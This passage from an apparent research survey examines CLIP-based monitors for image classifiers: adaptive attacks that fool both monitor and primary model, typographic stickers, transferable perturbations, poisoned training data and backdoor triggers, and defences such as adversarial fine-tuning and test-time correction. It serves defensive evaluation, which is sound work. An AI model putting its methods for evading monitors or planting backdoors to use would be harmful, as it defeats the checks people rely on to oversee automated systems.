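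The adaptive test showed that two models that each score 0% under attack don't combine to beat the best purpose-built defence of a few years earlier. It would have been surprising if they had, though the comparison isn't exact, since CLIP learned from much more data and classifiers have improved since 2021.

The force of this argument depends on whether a very slow classifier could be much more robust than a fast one. If it could, it would be unsurprising that a strong detector implies a slow, robust classifier. Tramèr doubts it, because the evidence so far suggests that robustness is limited more by the amount of training data than by computing power, and building the classifier from the detector requires no extra data. This is a judgement about current techniques and not part of the proof, so it justifies suspicion of claims made about a detector but can't show that they are false.

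Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks because they come with a proof that no change within the budget can cause a failure. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr cites guarantees 39% accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector guarantees 37% at 8/255, close to the 39% expected from the theorem. The option of raising an alarm therefore added about four points at 8/255. Multi-Shield's gains of about 3 and 6 points on adversarially trained classifiers are similar in size, but the methods are too different for the comparison to be more than suggestive.

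The theorem doesn't cover stickers. Its proof requires a measure of change under which the size of two combined changes is at most the sum of their sizes. The usual measure for a patch, the number of pixels in one connected region, doesn't meet this requirement, because two small patches in opposite corners are not equivalent to a single patch of twice the size. A very good detector for stickers on stop signs would therefore not imply a breakthrough in classification. The theorem also doesn't cover unfamiliar objects, since nobody has altered them.

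### What a convincing test looks like

Many earlier detectors failed once attackers adapted to them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Defences for language models have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that none of 12 defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions withstood strong adaptive attacks.

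A test of a monitor should therefore state what the attacker knows about each model and include an attacker who knows both. The results should also give the primary system's robust accuracy without the monitor, to show how much the monitor adds. For example, a figure of 62.7% is a gain of only 3.3 points when the classifier reaches 59.4% by itself. Abstentions should have their own column, for the same reason as in the Multi-Shield tests. An AUROC is not enough, because it can't be converted into the robust risk that Tramèr's check requires.

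Researchers can easily check whether an attack was any good by varying its strength. With a large enough budget, an attacker can replace one picture with a genuine picture of something else, and no monitor can flag that without also flagging ordinary images, so accuracy should fall to chance. Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector for handwritten digits passed an adaptive test in which the attacker's budget was larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit. It missed at most 5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 20%, which Tramèr takes as a sign that the attack was too weak.

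Multi-Shield's advantage over the unmonitored classifier grew as Villani and colleagues raised the attack budget, and VLAD's scores barely changed when the budget rose a hundredfold. Both results are warning signs. They make sense for attacks that barely affect CLIP, but a larger budget should make the monitor's task harder when the attacker targets both models. Villani and colleagues report their adaptive attack only at 8/255, so how its effect changes with the budget is unknown.

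Designers have little incentive to break their own work, so it helps if someone else runs the attack. AI agents can do part of this. In the later version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the best group of agents broke 37% of real published defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises, and newer models can probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

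## What weaknesses does CLIP itself bring, and can it be hardened?

CLIP's weights are public and many monitors would share them, so any weakness found in CLIP would apply to all of them. One of the best-measured weaknesses is that a handwritten word in the scene can override what the picture shows, and exploiting it takes no computing.

### Written words in the scene

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI discovered that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It likely works because CLIP was trained on web captions, which often repeat words visible in the picture, so a model can match pictures with captions partly by their lettering.

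*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 image-text models on 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word on a sticky note beside the object. The models had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Their accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the writing covered in the note's colour.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, writing covered | Accuracy, writing visible |
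|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | OpenAI's | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o (generative) | not public | 99.5% | 96.8% |

ViT-L/14 loses less than half as much accuracy when trained on CommonPool as when trained on OpenAI's data. An operator can therefore reduce the loss just by downloading different weights.

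The test is harsh because the written word is always one of the two possible answers. A monitor with a fixed list of labels is unlikely to be misled by the word "bakery" on a sign unless something on the list resembles it. But the test also used "pedestrian" and "no left turn", which could well be on a driving monitor's list.

Misleading text on an object would usually cause a false alarm in an agreement check. The primary system labels the object correctly, CLIP labels it with the written word, and a system like Multi-Shield withholds the correct answer. If the primary system makes the same mistake as CLIP, the monitor raises no alarm. A test for unfamiliar objects can also miss a billboard if the words on it make it more similar to a listed sign. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines typographic attacks that use physical stickers against household robots.

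In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced CLIP's typographic weakness to particular attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that determine which parts of the image contribute to the result. They broke down each head's output into simpler features and looked at which images activated each one. For some heads, these images had little in common except lettering. Their remedy stops those heads from passing information from the image to the final embedding.

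They also tested a gentler version that switches off a head only when it is unusually active. With $\varphi_i(x)$ for the size of head $i$'s contribution on image $x$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for its mean and standard deviation on text-free images, the condition is

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta .$$

The table averages the results over five CLIP models, and the last column also averages over four sets of images with misleading text. Two earlier remedies are Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to the text prompts, and *Dyslexify* (2025), which also suppresses attention heads.

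| Remedy | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 53.4% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 68.0% |
| Text-reading heads always off | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| Text-reading heads off when unusually active | 81.4% | 71.9% |

The loss was larger than average on the biggest model, where permanently switching off the heads lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. The gentler version lowered it by 0.4 points.

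Suppressing those heads could make CLIP worse at recognising traffic signs. The clean images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which writing seldom matters, but the word "STOP" is part of a stop sign and may be one reason CLIP still recognises the sign under stickers. A builder would have to measure the effect on real signs first. It might be safer to leave the heads on and record when they are unusually active, which could help explain a disagreement between the two models.

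### Perturbations that work on many CLIP models

Faint noise designed to fool one CLIP model often fools others, which have the same training objective and often similar data. X-Transfer, a 2025 attack, uses a single fixed perturbation to mislead many CLIP encoders across many images.

The effect also occurs in generative models that use CLIP's image encoder. M-Attack and FOA-Attack create images using public CLIP models, then use the images to attack other systems. *Backdoor as Probe* reports tests of both attacks on LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, with 100 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. On a scale where captions of clean images score 100, captions of the attacked images scored 21.1 and 19.1.

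In an agreement check, a perturbation that transfers between CLIP models causes a false alarm if it misleads only CLIP, and a missed attack if it gives CLIP and the monitored model the same wrong label. Because of this transfer, replacing one CLIP model with another, or keeping the choice secret, protects less than it seems to. SigLIP has a different design, but its objective is similar enough to CLIP's that an operator should test for transfer there too.

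### Poisoned data and backdoored weights

CLIP's training set is far too large to check by hand. Carlini and Terzis showed in 2021 that an attacker who planted three image-caption pairs in a training set of three million could make the model misclassify one chosen picture. With 300 planted pairs, the attacker could create a backdoor, so that the model gave a chosen label to any picture containing a particular small patch, called the trigger.

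A backdoored model behaves normally on pictures without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. Backdoors can also arise by accident. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that Conceptual Captions, a widely used public dataset, contains one, and that a popular open CLIP model had learned it.

If the primary system doesn't share the monitor's backdoor, a trigger in the scene would cause a false alarm, because only the monitor changes its answer. A primary system that started from the same weights is more dangerous, since both models might then agree on the attacker's label. When the monitor tests for unfamiliar objects, the trigger could make an unknown object match a listed name and go undetected.

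Semantic Shield (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) tries to prevent this during training. A language model lists visual details that should accompany each caption, and the training limits CLIP's attention to image regions that match none of them. A patch unrelated to the caption should then have little influence. This helps people who train CLIP, but not an operator who downloads a finished model.

Later defences act at other stages. Huang and colleagues search the data before training for planted pairs, whose embeddings have unusually few close neighbours. They could screen about three million pairs in 15 minutes on four data-centre graphics cards. BDetCLIP checks images as they arrive. It measures how well each image matches accurate class descriptions and scrambled ones, and flags the image if the two scores are unusually close. BDetCLIP suits a monitor best because the operator doesn't need the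 training data or a new model.

### When the primary system is also built on CLIP

Suppose the primary system and the monitor both use the same CLIP image embedding $u(x)$. The primary system may have a trained last layer and the monitor a list of prompts, but each answer depends on the picture only through $u(x)$. If an attacker alters a stop sign $z$ so that its embedding equals that of a real speed limit sign $x'$, then

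$$u(z)=u(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{alarm score}(z)=\text{alarm score}(x')$$

whenever the primary system also treats the two pictures alike. No choice of prompts, threshold or distance measure can separate them. An exact match is unlikely, but a close one may be enough. If the primary system is zero-shot CLIP with the same prompts, an agreement check is useless even without an attack, because both models always give the same answer.

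LLaVA shows how much the overlap can matter. All the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use the higher-resolution OpenAI encoder in the table above. That encoder matched 66% of the photographs to the written word instead of the object, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model was wrong on 60.5%. These shares add up to about 127%, so both must have been wrong on at least 27% of the photographs. Since there were only two possible answers, they gave the same wrong answer on those photographs. A check that compares their answers would therefore miss at least 44% of that LLaVA model's errors.

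However, models that share an encoder do not always make the same mistakes. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model reached 84.9% on the same photographs. The encoder must still pass on information about the object, and a larger language model seems better at using it. LLaVA also receives features from many parts of the image, whereas a CLIP monitor compares prompts with a single image embedding.

The simplest remedy is to choose a monitor with a different encoder, preferably one trained on different data. MirrorCheck's failure on UniDiffuser supports this, because the attacker had probably used the detector's own encoder.

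### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on images that an attack has altered. TeCoA, a 2023 method, attacks each training image, then adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked version still matches the correct class name. With $\theta$ for the encoder's weights, $v_k$ for the text embedding of class $k$ and $s$ for the logit scale, the objective is

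$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log\frac{e^{s\,u_\theta(x+\delta)\cdot v_y}}{\sum_k e^{s\,u_\theta(x+\delta)\cdot v_k}}\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. FARE, a 2024 method, needs no labels. It keeps the embedding of the attacked image close to the one that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the clean image:

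$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

PMG-AFT lies between the two. It trains on labels but adds penalties for moving away from the original CLIP's answers.

In *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on 16 datasets after fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet. They used a ten-step PGD attack.

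| Encoder and fine-tuning budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA, 1/255 | 40.3% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 35.6% | not reported | 10.0% |
| PMG-AFT, 1/255 | 42.3% | 28.8% | 7.0% |
| PMG-AFT, 4/255 | 37.6% | not reported | 10.7% |
| FARE, 1/255 | 51.0% | 20.0% | 1.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 46.2% | not reported | 3.7% |

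TeCoA gains about 24 points of accuracy against the weaker attack but loses 21 on clean images. FARE loses less accuracy on clean images but is also less robust. Training against stronger attacks lowers clean accuracy further, as *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) also reports.

This tradeoff is poor for a monitor, because almost all the images it checks are clean. On STL-10, TeCoA at the smaller budget lowered CLIP's clean accuracy from 96.4% to 87.4%. If the primary classifier were perfect, a monitor that flags disagreements with CLIP would raise false alarms on 12.6% of clean images instead of 3.6%. Hardening helps only when an attack reaches CLIP, and ordinary CLIP already holds up well against many attacks that target only the primary system.

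The averages may be too pessimistic for an operator with a specific task. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports much better results for TeCoA on ImageNet, with 51.2% clean and 47.6% robust accuracy, compared with 57.8% and 0.2% for ordinary CLIP. On CIFAR-10, TeCoA's clean accuracy was only 50.3%, compared with 86.1% for ordinary CLIP, probably because this version of TeCoA was trained on images much closer to ImageNet's. Fine-tuning on the operator's own traffic signs might therefore reduce accuracy on those signs only slightly, though it would probably damage the general abilities that let CLIP accept a new list of labels.

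### Correcting the image as it arrives

Other defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and try to undo the attack on each incoming image. Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack (TTC) builds on their finding that the embeddings of attacked images are unusually stable. It searches for a small change to the image that moves its embedding as far as possible from where it started. This can remove the attack's effect, but nothing directs the embedding towards the right class.

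Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC), which Liu, Du and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, adds that direction:

1. It runs a short counterattack like TTC's.
2. It makes slightly altered copies of the result and averages CLIP's class probabilities $p_k$ over them.
3. It uses these probabilities to mix the class-name embeddings into one target, $t_{\text{soft}}=\sum_k p_k t_k$.
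4. It searches for a small change $\delta$ to the original input that moves the embedding towards this target and away from the strongest competing class.
5. It classifies two altered copies of the corrected image and averages the results.

With $\hat y$ for the class that looks most likely after step 2, the search in step 4 maximises

$$\lambda\left[\cos\!\big(f(x+\delta),t_{\text{soft}}\big)-\max_{k\neq\hat y}\cos\!\big(f(x+\delta),t_k\big)\right]+\left\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\right\|_2^2 .$$

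The expression in brackets gives the direction, and the last term is TTC's original objective. The target is a mixture because the most likely class is often wrong under attack, but the correct class may still have a fair share of the probability.

SCC raised average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 51.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) also report results for stronger attacks:

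| Attack | CLIP | TTC | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 2.7% | 39.2% | 51.7% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1/255 | 1.8% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 7.4% | 36.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 27.9% |

Most of SCC's advantage over TTC comes from using several altered copies of the image. Robust accuracy was 39.2% without the copies or the text target, 39.8% with only the text target, 48.0% with only the copies, and 51.7% with both. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another defence, whose robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 6.0% without slight rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Many attacks apparently depend on the exact position of the pixels.

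These results overstate how well SCC would work against a well-informed attacker. In the paper's main tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but had no access to the defence, although the paper describes some of its attacks as adaptive. Xing and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks can defeat defences of this type.

### When attacked images score better than clean ones

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) shows how misleading such tests can be. This defence flips and rotates the image and measures how each change moves the CLIP embedding. If the movements point in similar directions, ATAC treats the image as attacked and uses their average direction to correct the embedding. Its robust accuracy was 80.9% over 13 datasets, higher than its 60.2% accuracy on clean images.

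Su and Balogh traced the unexpected gain in accuracy under attack to the attack itself, which used the true label to push the embedding directly away from the right class. The direction of that push shows where the right class was, so ATAC can reverse it. When the attack aimed for a chosen wrong class instead, ATAC's robust accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4% to 35.4%.

SCC shows signs of the same effect. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, it correctly classified 70.0% of attacked images and 54.4% of clean ones. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu et al., 2026) also found higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. A monitor may benefit less from this effect, because an attack on a separate primary system follows that system's gradient and reveals less about the right class in CLIP's embedding space.

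Su and Balogh also attacked ATAC and TTC with full knowledge of each defence. In one strategy they tried to avoid triggering the correction, and in the other they tried to make it fail. The second strategy worked better against both defences.

### A backdoor that works for the defender

*Backdoor as Probe*, from September 2026, turns the backdoor idea around by planting one that attacked images should set off. The method compares 1,000 clean ImageNet pictures with attacked copies to find a direction $t$ in which attacks shift the activations of one layer but clean images vary little. It then chooses an output direction $y$ that clean images rarely use and changes the layer's weights from $W$ to

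$$W' = W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}.$$

If the layer's input contains a component along $t$, the change adds a corresponding amount of $y$ to the output. For an input activation $h(x)$, the alarm score is the output's component along $y$, and the method treats the image as attacked if

$$\frac{y^{\top}}{\|y\|}\,W'h(x)\ge 1.93 .$$

The defense corrects only the flagged images. It first moves the embedding away from its current position, then steers the activations back towards those of clean images. Average robust accuracy on 16 datasets rose from 1.0% to 52.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. Clean images took 3.75 milliseconds each, and attacked images took 57.4 milliseconds.

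An attack that also tried to keep the alarm score low reduced robust accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%. The next table lists this result with those for TTC and ATAC. The rows are not directly comparable because the tests of TTC and ATAC used six other datasets and a larger budget (4/255 instead of 1/255).

| Defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker avoids triggering it | Attacker makes the correction fail |
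|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 24.3% | 7.2% |
| Backdoor as Probe | 39.6% | 27.2% | not reported |

The 27.2% is encouraging, since CLIP without the defence scored 0.3% against the same attack. But the attacker did not try the strategy that worked best against the other two defences, so it is better to treat 27.2% as an upper limit. The defence also did little for LLaVA, raising its caption scores only to 24.6 under M-Attack and 23.6 under FOA-Attack.

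Correction can still compare reasonably well with fine-tuning when the attacker knows about the correction. On the six datasets where ATAC kept 7.2% accuracy under such an attack, TeCoA averaged 6.8% against ordinary PGD. ATAC's clean accuracy on those datasets was 57.3%, compared with 32.5% for TeCoA. For a monitor, that difference means far fewer false alarms, although neither method protects much at this attack budget.

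### Would a hardened CLIP make a better monitor?

Villani and colleagues left it to future work to test a hardened CLIP as the monitor of a separate model, and no published study seems to have done so. The experiments above measure whether an attack changes CLIP's own answers.

They do allow a rough prediction. On any image where the monitor stays correct throughout the attacker's budget, the two models cannot agree on a wrong label, so the attack must fail, however weak the primary system is. If abstentions count as successes, then

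$$\text{robust accuracy of the pair}\;\ge\;\text{robust accuracy of the monitor}.$$

PMG-AFT's robust accuracy on STL-10 was 35.4% against ten-step PGD at a budget of 4/255. A classifier paired with a CLIP monitor hardened this way should therefore reach at least about 35% at that budget, although a stronger attack might lower the figure. That minimum is below the 43.3% that Multi-Shield reached on the same dataset with ordinary CLIP, even though Multi-Shield faced an attack on both models at 8/255. The hardened pair should exceed its minimum, by an amount that has to be measured experimentally, because the attacker needs one image that fools both models. PMG-AFT also lowers clean accuracy on STL-10 from 96.4% to 84.4%, which would more than quadruple the false alarms if the monitor were paired with a perfect classifier.

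Hardening could also weaken A4D. Its score is a weighted sum of similarities, so for some fixed vector $w$ it can change by at most

$$|s(z)-s(x)|\le \|w\|\,\|u(z)-u(x)\| .$$

FARE trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of attacked images close to the original clean ones, which shrinks the right-hand side. Recalibrating A4D on the hardened encoder might recover some of the loss if the embeddings of clean images also vary less under that encoder.

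Detectors that add noise to the image face the same uncertainty. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how far weak and strong random noise move an image's CLIP embedding. In its tests, stronger noise increased the movement much more for attacked images than for clean ones. A hardened encoder should react less to noise for both kinds of image, so the gap might disappear.

An operator who wants both kinds of protection could run two encoders, a hardened one for the agreement check and the original for detecting unusual reactions. On a fast graphics card, the second encoder would add only a few milliseconds per image. An attacker would then have to mislead the hardened encoder without causing an unusual reaction in the original. That may be difficult, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.
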